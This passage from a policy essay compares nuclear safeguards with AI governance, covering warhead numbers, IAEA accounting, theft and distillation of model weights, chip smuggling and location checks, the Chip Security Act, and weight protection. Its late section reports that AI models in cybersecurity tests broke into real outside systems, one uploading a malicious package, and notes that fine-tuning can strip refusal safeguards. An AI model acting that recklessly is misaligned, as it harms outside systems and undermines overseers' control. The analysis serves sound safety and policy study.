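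Others think politics decided everything that mattered. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to 12,187 by the start of 2026, a drop of 83%. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) note that officials often credit recent arms control agreements for the reduction, but that the great majority of it came in the 1990s. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and neither side had much use for so many weapons. No new technology had made them unnecessary. This view is also supported by the survey, where the median participant thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would roughly triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, a far larger effect than they expected from an accidental explosion.

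However, an 83% fall in warheads does not mean an 83% fall in risk. Fewer warheads mean fewer accidents, but about 2,100 are still on high alert, enough for a false alarm to end in catastrophe. Part of the decline has also recently reversed. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the world total fell by 144 in the latest year, while the number available for military use rose by 141 to 9,745. Governments can reverse arms reductions within a few years, whereas a strong link keeps working until somebody removes it. The settlement of the 1990s was possible only because no accident or false alarm had started a war before then, and engineers can claim some credit for that.

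A third view is that engineering and politics worked only in combination, so nobody can divide the credit between them. Arms control treaties are the strongest evidence for this. Suppose the risk is 1% a year. Satellites and inspection equipment alone would not reduce it, because there would be no agreement to check. Goodwill alone would reduce it to 0.9%. With both, the rivals could sign a treaty they trust, and the risk would fall to 0.5%. Removing the equipment would then raise the risk by 0.4 points, and removing the goodwill would raise it by 0.5. These contributions add up to 0.9 points, but the whole reduction was only 0.5, so any way of dividing it between the two is a convention.

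This argument is correct for treaties, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its supporters want. A government deciding whether to pay for better seismometers needs to know how much they would add under current or expected political conditions. That amount is meaningful even if it is hard to estimate, and knowing it doesn't require dividing the credit for past reductions in risk. Some devices also need no cooperation from a rival. They still need a budget and armed forces willing to install them, as the slow refits of American warheads showed, but a government can provide both by itself.

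Safety measures may have made larger and readier arsenals acceptable. Weaver describes an early military study that put the lifetime chance of an accidental explosion at one in 10 million for a weapon kept in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it put the chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding at one in five per decade and treated an atomic bomb explosion as certain. The Air Force nevertheless kept as many as 50 to 70 armed B-52s in the air in the early 1960s, according to The Defense Monitor. After accidents, military spokesmen assured the public that a nuclear explosion was "essentially impossible". It's hard to believe that commanders would have flown so many bombs, or that the public would have accepted it, if they had thought the switches were useless. General Stevenson's enthusiasm for locks, which let him spread his weapons out, is more direct evidence.

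This argument usually fails for accidents alone. If a new safety system reduces the chance of an explosion in a crash from one in a thousand to one in a million, the Air Force would have to crash a thousand times as many bombs to cancel the benefit. The argument is much stronger for other routes. In the four-route example, the devices reduce the risk by 0.18 percentage points. That benefit would disappear if they also encouraged a government to keep its missiles readier to fire, and this raised the false-alarm risk from 0.3% to 0.48%.

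But the timing doesn't fit a general rule that safer weapons lead to bigger arsenals. The United States had built a huge stockpile before it had coded locks, and it added the modern safety system to that stockpile mostly after the world total of warheads had peaked. Feaver's worry about a small arsenal still in storage is more convincing.

### Acting alone, making agreements and refusing them

People disagree about how much credit engineering deserves partly because they treat all technical work alike. A state can adopt a lock, a strong link or a better error check alone, and it works even if the rival never hears of it. It is easiest to argue that measures like these reduced risk, because that requires comparing the same warhead or computer with and without them, rather than working out how world politics would have gone otherwise.

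Some other measures are less independent than they look. Barrett and colleagues estimated the effect of keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, which would give its leaders more time to assess an alarm. In their model, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country did this, and to 0.3% if both did. But moving the submarines achieves nothing if the other country doesn't believe they have moved, because its leaders will still act as if missiles could arrive within minutes. Submarines are built to be hard to find, so it is difficult to prove where they are.

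Satellites, seismometers and inspection equipment have a different role because they help make agreements possible. They contribute nothing to arms control until rivals want a limit, but they matter a great deal if fear of cheating is the last obstacle. Their contribution therefore depends on politics in a way that a strong link's does not. The technology for checking the nuclear test ban has existed for years, but the median expert in the survey gave the ban a 6.5% chance of entering into force on the survey's timetable. The median estimate was that its entry into force would lower the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 10%.

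Measures a government could carry out at home can also depend on politics. Williams and colleagues asked about "failsafe reviews", in which every nuclear state would look for ways its own weapons might be used by accident or mistake and plan how to prevent them. The median expert expected these reviews to reduce the risk by 20% if adopted, but saw only a 15% chance that states would adopt them. The superforecasters' figures were 10% and 7%. Multiplying each group's two figures gives an expected reduction of about 3% for the experts and 0.7% for the superforecasters. Sceptics in the survey said that accidents contribute little to the risk, that nuclear states already review their own systems, and that North Korea and Israel would be unlikely to take part.

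Technical doubts can also serve as a pretext for refusing an agreement. Motives are hard to prove, and an official with an honest doubt may also welcome the excuse. One way to judge sincerity is whether the doubter supports gathering the missing evidence. By that standard, the American government's doubts about a test ban around 1960 were at least partly sincere, since it paid for research that resolved some of them. The accusations about Soviet yields seem less sincere, because the two governments took so long to arrange a calibration test.

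Another way to test the objection is to consider a proposal that avoids it. Barrett and colleagues write that a major reason governments have not lowered alert levels is the difficulty of verifying them. Each side fears that the other would secretly return its missiles to alert. Podvig proposed that each country take its missiles off alert for some of the time without revealing when, so that an attacker could never count on finding them unready. This requires no inspectors or agreement. In the model, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.7% if one country does this half the time, and to 0.5% if both do.

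One honest objection to that plan is that one side might learn to detect when the other's missiles were off alert, which would give it a reason to strike at that moment. A government could test for this by having its own experts try to detect the change. But if a government has cited verification as its only reason for keeping its missiles ready, and still refuses to consider a plan that needs no verification, it probably has another reason.

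## Fissile material and copyable software

Governments have controlled fissile material more successfully than bomb designs. Spies took the designs to Moscow in the 1940s, but a state that has the drawings still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials are expensive, give off radiation, and come from large plants that are hard to hide, and a kilogram used in one bomb can't be used in another. A trained AI model is also expensive but has none of the other properties, so people who want nuclear-style controls on AI usually propose controlling the chips that train and run it.

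### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants in states that have promised not to build bombs. Its inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers, measure their contents, and compare the results with the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

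The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium still inside used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors have to check materials more often when they can be converted more quickly.

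Some critics think these quantities are far too high. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council proposes cutting them by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

For each plant, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

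A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg should have 250 kg left. If inspectors find 249 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. When the material consists of sealed items such as fuel assemblies, the unaccounted-for amount should be zero. Powders and liquids are harder to account for because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg a year, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors can't rely on the annual accounts alone.

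Accounting also covers only material that inspectors know about. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, some of it near sites they were already inspecting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The IAEA responded by seeking wider powers to look for undeclared work.

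### Why a stolen model leaves no gap

Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. If a model has a trillion of these numbers, called parameters, and each takes up one byte, the file is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

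or about 2 hours and 13 minutes. The original is still there afterwards. An inspector who applied the IAEA's equation to the developer's servers would find nothing missing. Police who recovered the stolen file could not tell how many other copies existed, whereas police who recover a kilogram of uranium have reduced the thief's stock by a kilogram.

A hacker or an employee could steal a model's weights, and people who have permission to hold them can also leak them. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

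A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In this method, called distillation, the rival sends the model many questions through the ordinary paid service and trains its own model on the answers. In 2023 a Stanford group trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result is an imitation, and the rival still needs a model to start from. But guarding the weights does not prevent distillation, so a developer has to notice suspicious customers, who may look much like legitimate ones.

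### Companies that give the weights away

Many developers publish their weights deliberately. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run it (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). Two of the largest such releases came in autumn 2026. In late October, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. About a week later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

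Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes compressed. Even the compressed version is far too big for a home computer's graphics card (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), but a company or university with suitable servers could run it.

Open models are usually a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and counted the days since a closed model on public sale first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months,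 and cites the research group Epoch AI's figure of four months.

These figures depend heavily on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because people design each benchmark around the models of its time. 问舟 reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but only 13th overall on a ranking based on real users' sessions. The estimates also start from the day a closed model went on sale, and its developer may have had it privately for some time before that, so the true lag is probably longer. It is still short compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the first American bomb.

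Both companies took precautions before publishing. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, which it says reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Mistral reports that Large 4, as published, refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that users can cheaply remove such safeguards by training a model further. A determined user could also train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

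### Chips as the fissile material of AI

Since the weights are so hard to contain, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. The most detailed version of the argument is by Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In outline it runs:

1. Training a powerful model takes a very large number of specialised chips.
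2. Only a few firms can make those chips.
3. Governments can count the chips and find out who has them.
4. A government that controls the chips can therefore control who builds powerful models.

**Training takes many chips.** This is still true, but "many" is already fewer than it was. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues wrote that advanced models typically needed tens of thousands of chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 in roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip managed 10^15 useful operations a second, the total over 60 days would be

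4,000 × 5,200,000 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

A 2023 American executive order directed officials to draft identity checks for foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations. By a rough estimate, training Large 4 took only a fifth as many operations.

Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. If they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, then after five years a developer could match Large 4 in the same two months with 125 chips. The chips get cheaper as well. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) cites a study in which the cost of the same performance fell by about 30% a year. Together, these trends would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $500,000 in five years.

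The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the IAEA can keep its "significant quantity" at 25 kg for decades. An equivalent threshold for chips would shrink every year as algorithms improved, and inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller owners. Chip controls can still preserve the lead of whoever has the most chips, since better algorithms help large developers too, but they can't permanently keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and want the leading developers to use the delay to build defences.

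Training normally requires the chips to be in one place, because they exchange updates to the whole model after every step and need very fast connections to do so. If two sites had to send each other a terabyte over the gigabit link described above, each exchange would take 8,000 seconds, and 100,000 steps would take 25 years. But if each site worked alone for 500 steps between exchanges, there would be only 200 exchanges, which would take about 19 days. Sastry and colleagues called widely scattered training technically infeasible in early 2024. Later that year, the company Prime Intellect used infrequent exchanges to train a model across three continents, although the model had only 10 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as Large 4. Spreading training across sites makes each site harder to notice but does not reduce the total number of chips, so a government that tracked chip sales could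 still find evidence of it.

**Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.** If each chip has 190 gigabytes of memory, six can hold a one-terabyte model, compared with the 4,000 that trained Large 4. Someone who obtains the weights skips the expensive training stage, which is the most serious weakness in the comparison with uranium. Sastry and colleagues say that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to this. A thief who wanted to run 600 copies at once would still need about 3,600 chips, so controls on chips can limit how much someone does with a stolen model. But a single copy may be enough to help plan an attack.

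The supply of AI chips is more concentrated than anything comparable in the nuclear industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates countries' nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nobody can invent a substitute for fissile material, but the advantage that concentrated chip supply gives to controlling AI may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that Chinese firms can eventually match the technology and that export controls give them more reason to try.

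**Governments can count chips.** In one respect chips are easier to account for than plutonium, because they come as separate items. If an owner should have 4,000 and inspectors find 3,990, ten are missing, with no measurement error. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a register could exclude ordinary computers. However, chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them as they might detect plutonium, and smugglers have already taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that an owner could also hide chips in a military site or among ordinary servers.

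Counting the chips also doesn't reveal their use. Civil and military nuclear work are less sharply divided than Klyman and Piliero think. They argue that the division helps nuclear controls, because enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium have no peaceful purpose. But some power stations burn recycled plutonium, and the same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material. An inspector can still measure how enriched a uranium sample is, whereas the same chips can train a model for drug discovery or for designing poisons, and physically inspecting them doesn't show which. Because most uses of the chips are civilian, strict controls would also cost ordinary businesses far more than uranium controls do.

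Chip controls can therefore slow a competitor that has to train its own large model, but they do much less to hinder a group that only wants to run a model somebody else has released.

### Does the comparison still help?

The AI Frontiers article argues against using nuclear controls as a model for AI. It says that AI is useful almost everywhere and has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. It adds that AI's strategic value rises gradually as models improve, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. The article describes nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members have something that nobody else can get. It favors building on existing regulators and technical standards bodies.

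Their point about gradual value partly supports chip controls. If being a few months behind is a real disadvantage, controls that cause such a delay are useful even if some chips get through. Controls on weapons-grade uranium are worthwhile even though some has been stolen, so smuggling alone doesn't show that chip controls aren't. The better objection is that chip smugglers may move enough to matter, whereas known uranium thefts have mostly involved much less than a bomb requires.

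Despite their criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero agree with supporters of chip controls that advanced models need a finite physical input and that governments could restrict it. But they think preventing a model's spread is next to impossible once it exists. They also note that private firms lead the field, with companies building 51 notable models in 2023 and governments building two. They would therefore restrict behaviour as well as technology, citing as a precedent the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to use hacking to steal intellectual property. Such a promise doesn't require anyone to contain software, but it is hard to enforce.

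In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Many acknowledge the differences between nuclear technology and AI that critics raise, including the speed of AI progress, the role of private companies and the difficulty of monitoring software.

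Hatz replies that comparing the two technologies can be useful even if they are unlike. The comparison supplies ideas for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously debated international ownership of nuclear materials. Finally, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed this plan for international ownership in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Chip controls run by the United States and its allies invite the same suspicion from China.

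This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it also supports much of the critics' case against copying nuclear institutions. If the main lesson of the IAEA is that its methods won't work on software, the critics were right about the policy. Hatz also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Authors who consider the comparison useless would seldom write such a work, so the sample can't show how widely scholars accept the comparison.

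### Which safeguards carry over

| Nuclear safeguard | Applied to model weights | Applied to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the accounts | Fails, because copying leaves nothing missing | Works well, because chips are separate items |
| Radiation detectors at borders | Fail | Fail |
| Seals and cameras at known sites | Can't stop copying over a network | Work, if the owner declares the site |
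| Export controls | Little use once the file is public | Work while few firms make the chips |
| Measuring enrichment | No equivalent | Inspectors can measure a chip's power but not its purpose |
| Recovering stolen goods | Other copies may remain | Works, because the thief loses the chip |

The measures that could still work for weights must be taken before anyone outside the developer has a copy. The developer can guard the weights, test the model for dangerous abilities, remove hazardous training data, and decide whether to publish. Mistral allowed about three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights so that developers, security specialists and government authorities could test it. If they had found something alarming, Mistral could have withheld the weights. After the release, it could only stop offering the model on its own servers, and everyone who had downloaded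 a copy would still have it.

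## Technical controls on AI chips and models

Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and later led the RAND Corporation, has called for a "permissive action link for AI". He meant a safety technology that, like the locks on nuclear weapons, a country would want its rivals to use too.

The nuclear lock had several advantages. It was a physical device inside the weapon, so nobody could copy the weapon and leave the lock behind. The weapon's owner wanted the lock and normally kept custody of the weapon. The chain of command settled who could authorize the weapon's use. The lock blocked only one act, which nobody expected to perform on an ordinary day.

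No proposal for AI has all of these advantages. Chips are physical objects, but an exported chip belongs to a customer who may not want a lock on it. A developer owns its model weights and usually has good reason to guard them, but a thief can copy them. Authorized use is also harder to define, because many people use chips and models all day.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any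 of these sales.

The total number of smuggled chips is uncertain because some smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. The total would be about 600,000 H100 equivalents if that is half of the smuggling, or 3 million if it is a tenth. Epoch AI's own estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's computing power for AI.

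Location verification means any method of checking that an exported chip is where its seller or owner says it is. One method times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature made with a secret key, which shows which chip replied. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most half of that time going each way, so the chip is within

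10/2 × 200 = 1,000 km

of the server. Indirect cables and slow equipment add delay, so the chip may be much closer than this, but it can't be farther away.

Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on where the server is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, so a reply to a server there within 10 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 1,000 km, is good evidence that the chip isn't in mainland China. A 25-millisecond reply allows a distance of up to 2,500 km, so it can't rule out part of southern China, even if the chip is close to the server on a slow connection. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China.

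CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compared five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, signal timing, and estimating a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The criteria were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal timing met all four. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

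The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method. This makes sense because another signal costs almost nothing once the system exists, while another inspection requires another trip. The simulations can't show how many smugglers would give up, though, and Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that this is unknowable.

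CSET recommends using signal timing to check chips' locations, with inspectors following up suspicious results, but warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Suppose a million chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 1% of them. A check that flags 95% of the diverted chips, and 1% of the legitimate ones because of network faults and bad records, would flag 9,500 diverted chips and 9,900 legitimate ones. About half of the flags would be wrong, so they would be useful leads for inspectors but a poor basis for switching chips off automatically.

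A location check also can't show who is using a chip. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass every location check. A nuclear lock, by contrast, restricts who can authorize the weapon's use, wherever the weapon is.

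### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology for tracking chips was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts consulted by Reuters agreed. Foster wanted rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and seven other House members introduced on 15 May 2025, focused on location. Reuters (2025) reported that it would have required chipmakers to build location verification into chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month.

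The bill's requirements became looser and its deadlines longer as it moved through Congress. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of safeguard, including periodic audits at the customer's site. The department would have a year to require one, up from 180 days in the original. It would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then take two more to require them. The original said that Commerce "shall" require these stronger mechanisms, but the committee's version said "may". If the bill became law in December 2026 on those terms, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones until December 2030, if ever.

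Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors dealt with this by making some visits at short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster described Nvidia's opinion differently in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. He said that the company's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that when technical safeguards came up they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

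This is the recollection of one man, who sponsors the bill. But the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. That makes it hard to believe the checks are infeasible. It is fairer to object that they are untested, since a prototype that works in a laboratory may not work across thousands of data centres with different networks and some dishonest owners. Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at global scale before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it.

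Nvidia may now be gathering the missing evidence itself. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). This could serve as a large trial if Nvidia lets outsiders examine the results. But it also makes Nvidia responsible for identifying wrongdoing by its own customers. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers in order to avoid conflicts of interest.

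By then the bill was close to passing. In July lawmakers had moved to add it and two other chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill, and Beijing had denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

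Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. On 4 December the final text was still expected within days. According to Faisal, the act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department chose inventory software of the kind CSET examined, exporters could comply using a method that CSET considers insecure.

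### Chips that need permission to run

The closest hardware equivalent of a permissive action link would be a chip that stops or slows down without a valid licence. The chip would store a regulator's public key and count its operations. The regulator would issue a licence, a signed message that names the chip and grants it a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, add the allowance to its counter, and need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues examined this design for RAND in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), along with a second that would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of other chips. Under the second design, the owner could still run models but would find it harder to train large ones.

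If each licence covered 30 days' worth of operations, Mistral would have needed a renewal about halfway through training Large 4, and a regulator could have refused it. Sastry and colleagues suggested going further and dividing the power to unlock a very large training run among several parties, as some nuclear locks divide a code between two people. But the counter would not show what the computing was for.

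Chip licensing is less mature than location checks. Modern chips already have some of the parts, such as secret keys and the ability to refuse unapproved software when they start up. Keeping a licence secure on a chip that a hostile owner can take apart is much harder. Agnew argued that imperfect locks on a nuclear weapon are still useful because they give its owner time to recover it. That argument doesn't help much with chips, because nobody is likely to recover a chip smuggled into a data centre in China.

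Delaying a smuggler is still useful because chips go out of date. If the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a chip that sits idle for two years loses about half its value. Unlike a terrorist, who needs only one bomb, a smuggler would need thousands of working chips.

Buyers also worry that whoever can license a chip can disable it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, answered in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that its chips had none of these features and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. An attacker who found a flaw in a kill switch, or stole the regulator's key to it, could disable chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones.

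The objection is much weaker against a location check that can only report where a chip is, since nobody can use it to turn the chip off. A Chinese company may still be suspicious, because it can't easily inspect everything inside an American chip. A Pakistani general offered an American lock would have had the same worry. Chip controls fail Matheny's test mainly because a rival has no reason to want them. Unlike a nuclear lock, which protects its owner from thieves and rebels, a tracker or licence on an exported chip protects the seller's government from the chip's owner.

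### Guarding weights and removing dangerous knowledge

Protection of model weights fits the nuclear comparison better in this respect, because the developer is guarding its own property. The methods are also familiar. In May 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that access to certain models' weights would need authorization from two people, much like the two-person rule. It also limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. Copying a one-terabyte file over a gigabit link takes a little over two hours. If the limit were one megabit a second, it would take

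8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds,

or about 93 days, which gives the developer much longer to notice. The limit does little harm to ordinary customers, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights.

Developers who publish their weights can't use these measures, but they can leave dangerous material out of the training data. This is more like one-point safety in a nuclear weapon than a lock, because it is part of the design and doesn't depend on anyone holding a code.

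Constantin reports that Moonshot's removal of hacking material lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Without the removal it would have gained 57.5 points, so the precaution cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming used for harmful ends, and a developer can't remove that skill from a model it sells to programmers.

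Removal may work better for knowledge that is rarer and more specialised. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering caused no measured loss of unrelated abilities, and the models remained weak in that area through up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. That is much more durable than teaching a finished model to refuse. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

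A developer that removes dangerous material also makes its model somewhat less useful, because defending computers takes many of the same skills as attacking them. Moonshot accepted this loss without a government order. Rivals could do the same without inspecting each other's chips, but they would have to trust each other's claims or test the finished models.

### A simulation that was connected to the internet

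Developers test a model on simulated attacks to learn how dangerous it is before they decide how to guard it or whether to publish it. These tests can cause harm. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

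Anthropic only partly blamed the connection. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 is a useful comparison, though not one that Anthropic makes. In both cases engineers were running a legitimate test, and the barrier between the test and the real world failed. In 1979 simulated missiles appeared on live displays, and officers could have taken them for a real attack, whereas in 2026 the models treated real systems as part of an exercise. The officers had other sources of information and were trained to doubt a warning, while the models had been told what to believe and gave too little weight to signs that it was false.

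A closed network with no route to the internet is the AI-testing equivalent of NORAD's separate test facility. It would have prevented the break-ins whether or not the models realised where they were, and it doesn't depend on training them to behave better. Some tests need outside software, but engineers can often copy it into the closed network beforehand. A closed network can't correct the recklessness that Anthropic found, which could matter again when a customer gives the same model real access.

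Isolating tests of AI models is closer to Matheny's idea than tracking chips is. Developers want isolation for their own protection, and it also benefits their rivals, because a model that escapes from a test in one country can break into computers in another. Isolation also requires very little of the tacit knowledge that made complex nuclear locks hard to share. If Ding's theory is right, the United States and China could exchange advice about isolating tests even while their scientists have little contact.

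## Verifying an international agreement on AI

A developer that isolates its tests protects itself, so its rivals have little need to check that it does. A limit on how powerful a model anyone may train is different, because a developer that complies falls behind one that cheats. Each side would therefore want to check the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments might verify compliance with such agreements. It assumes that both sides want an agreement but that either might make a well-funded attempt to cheat. Inspectors would need to know where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and what the resulting model can do.

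### Counting the chips

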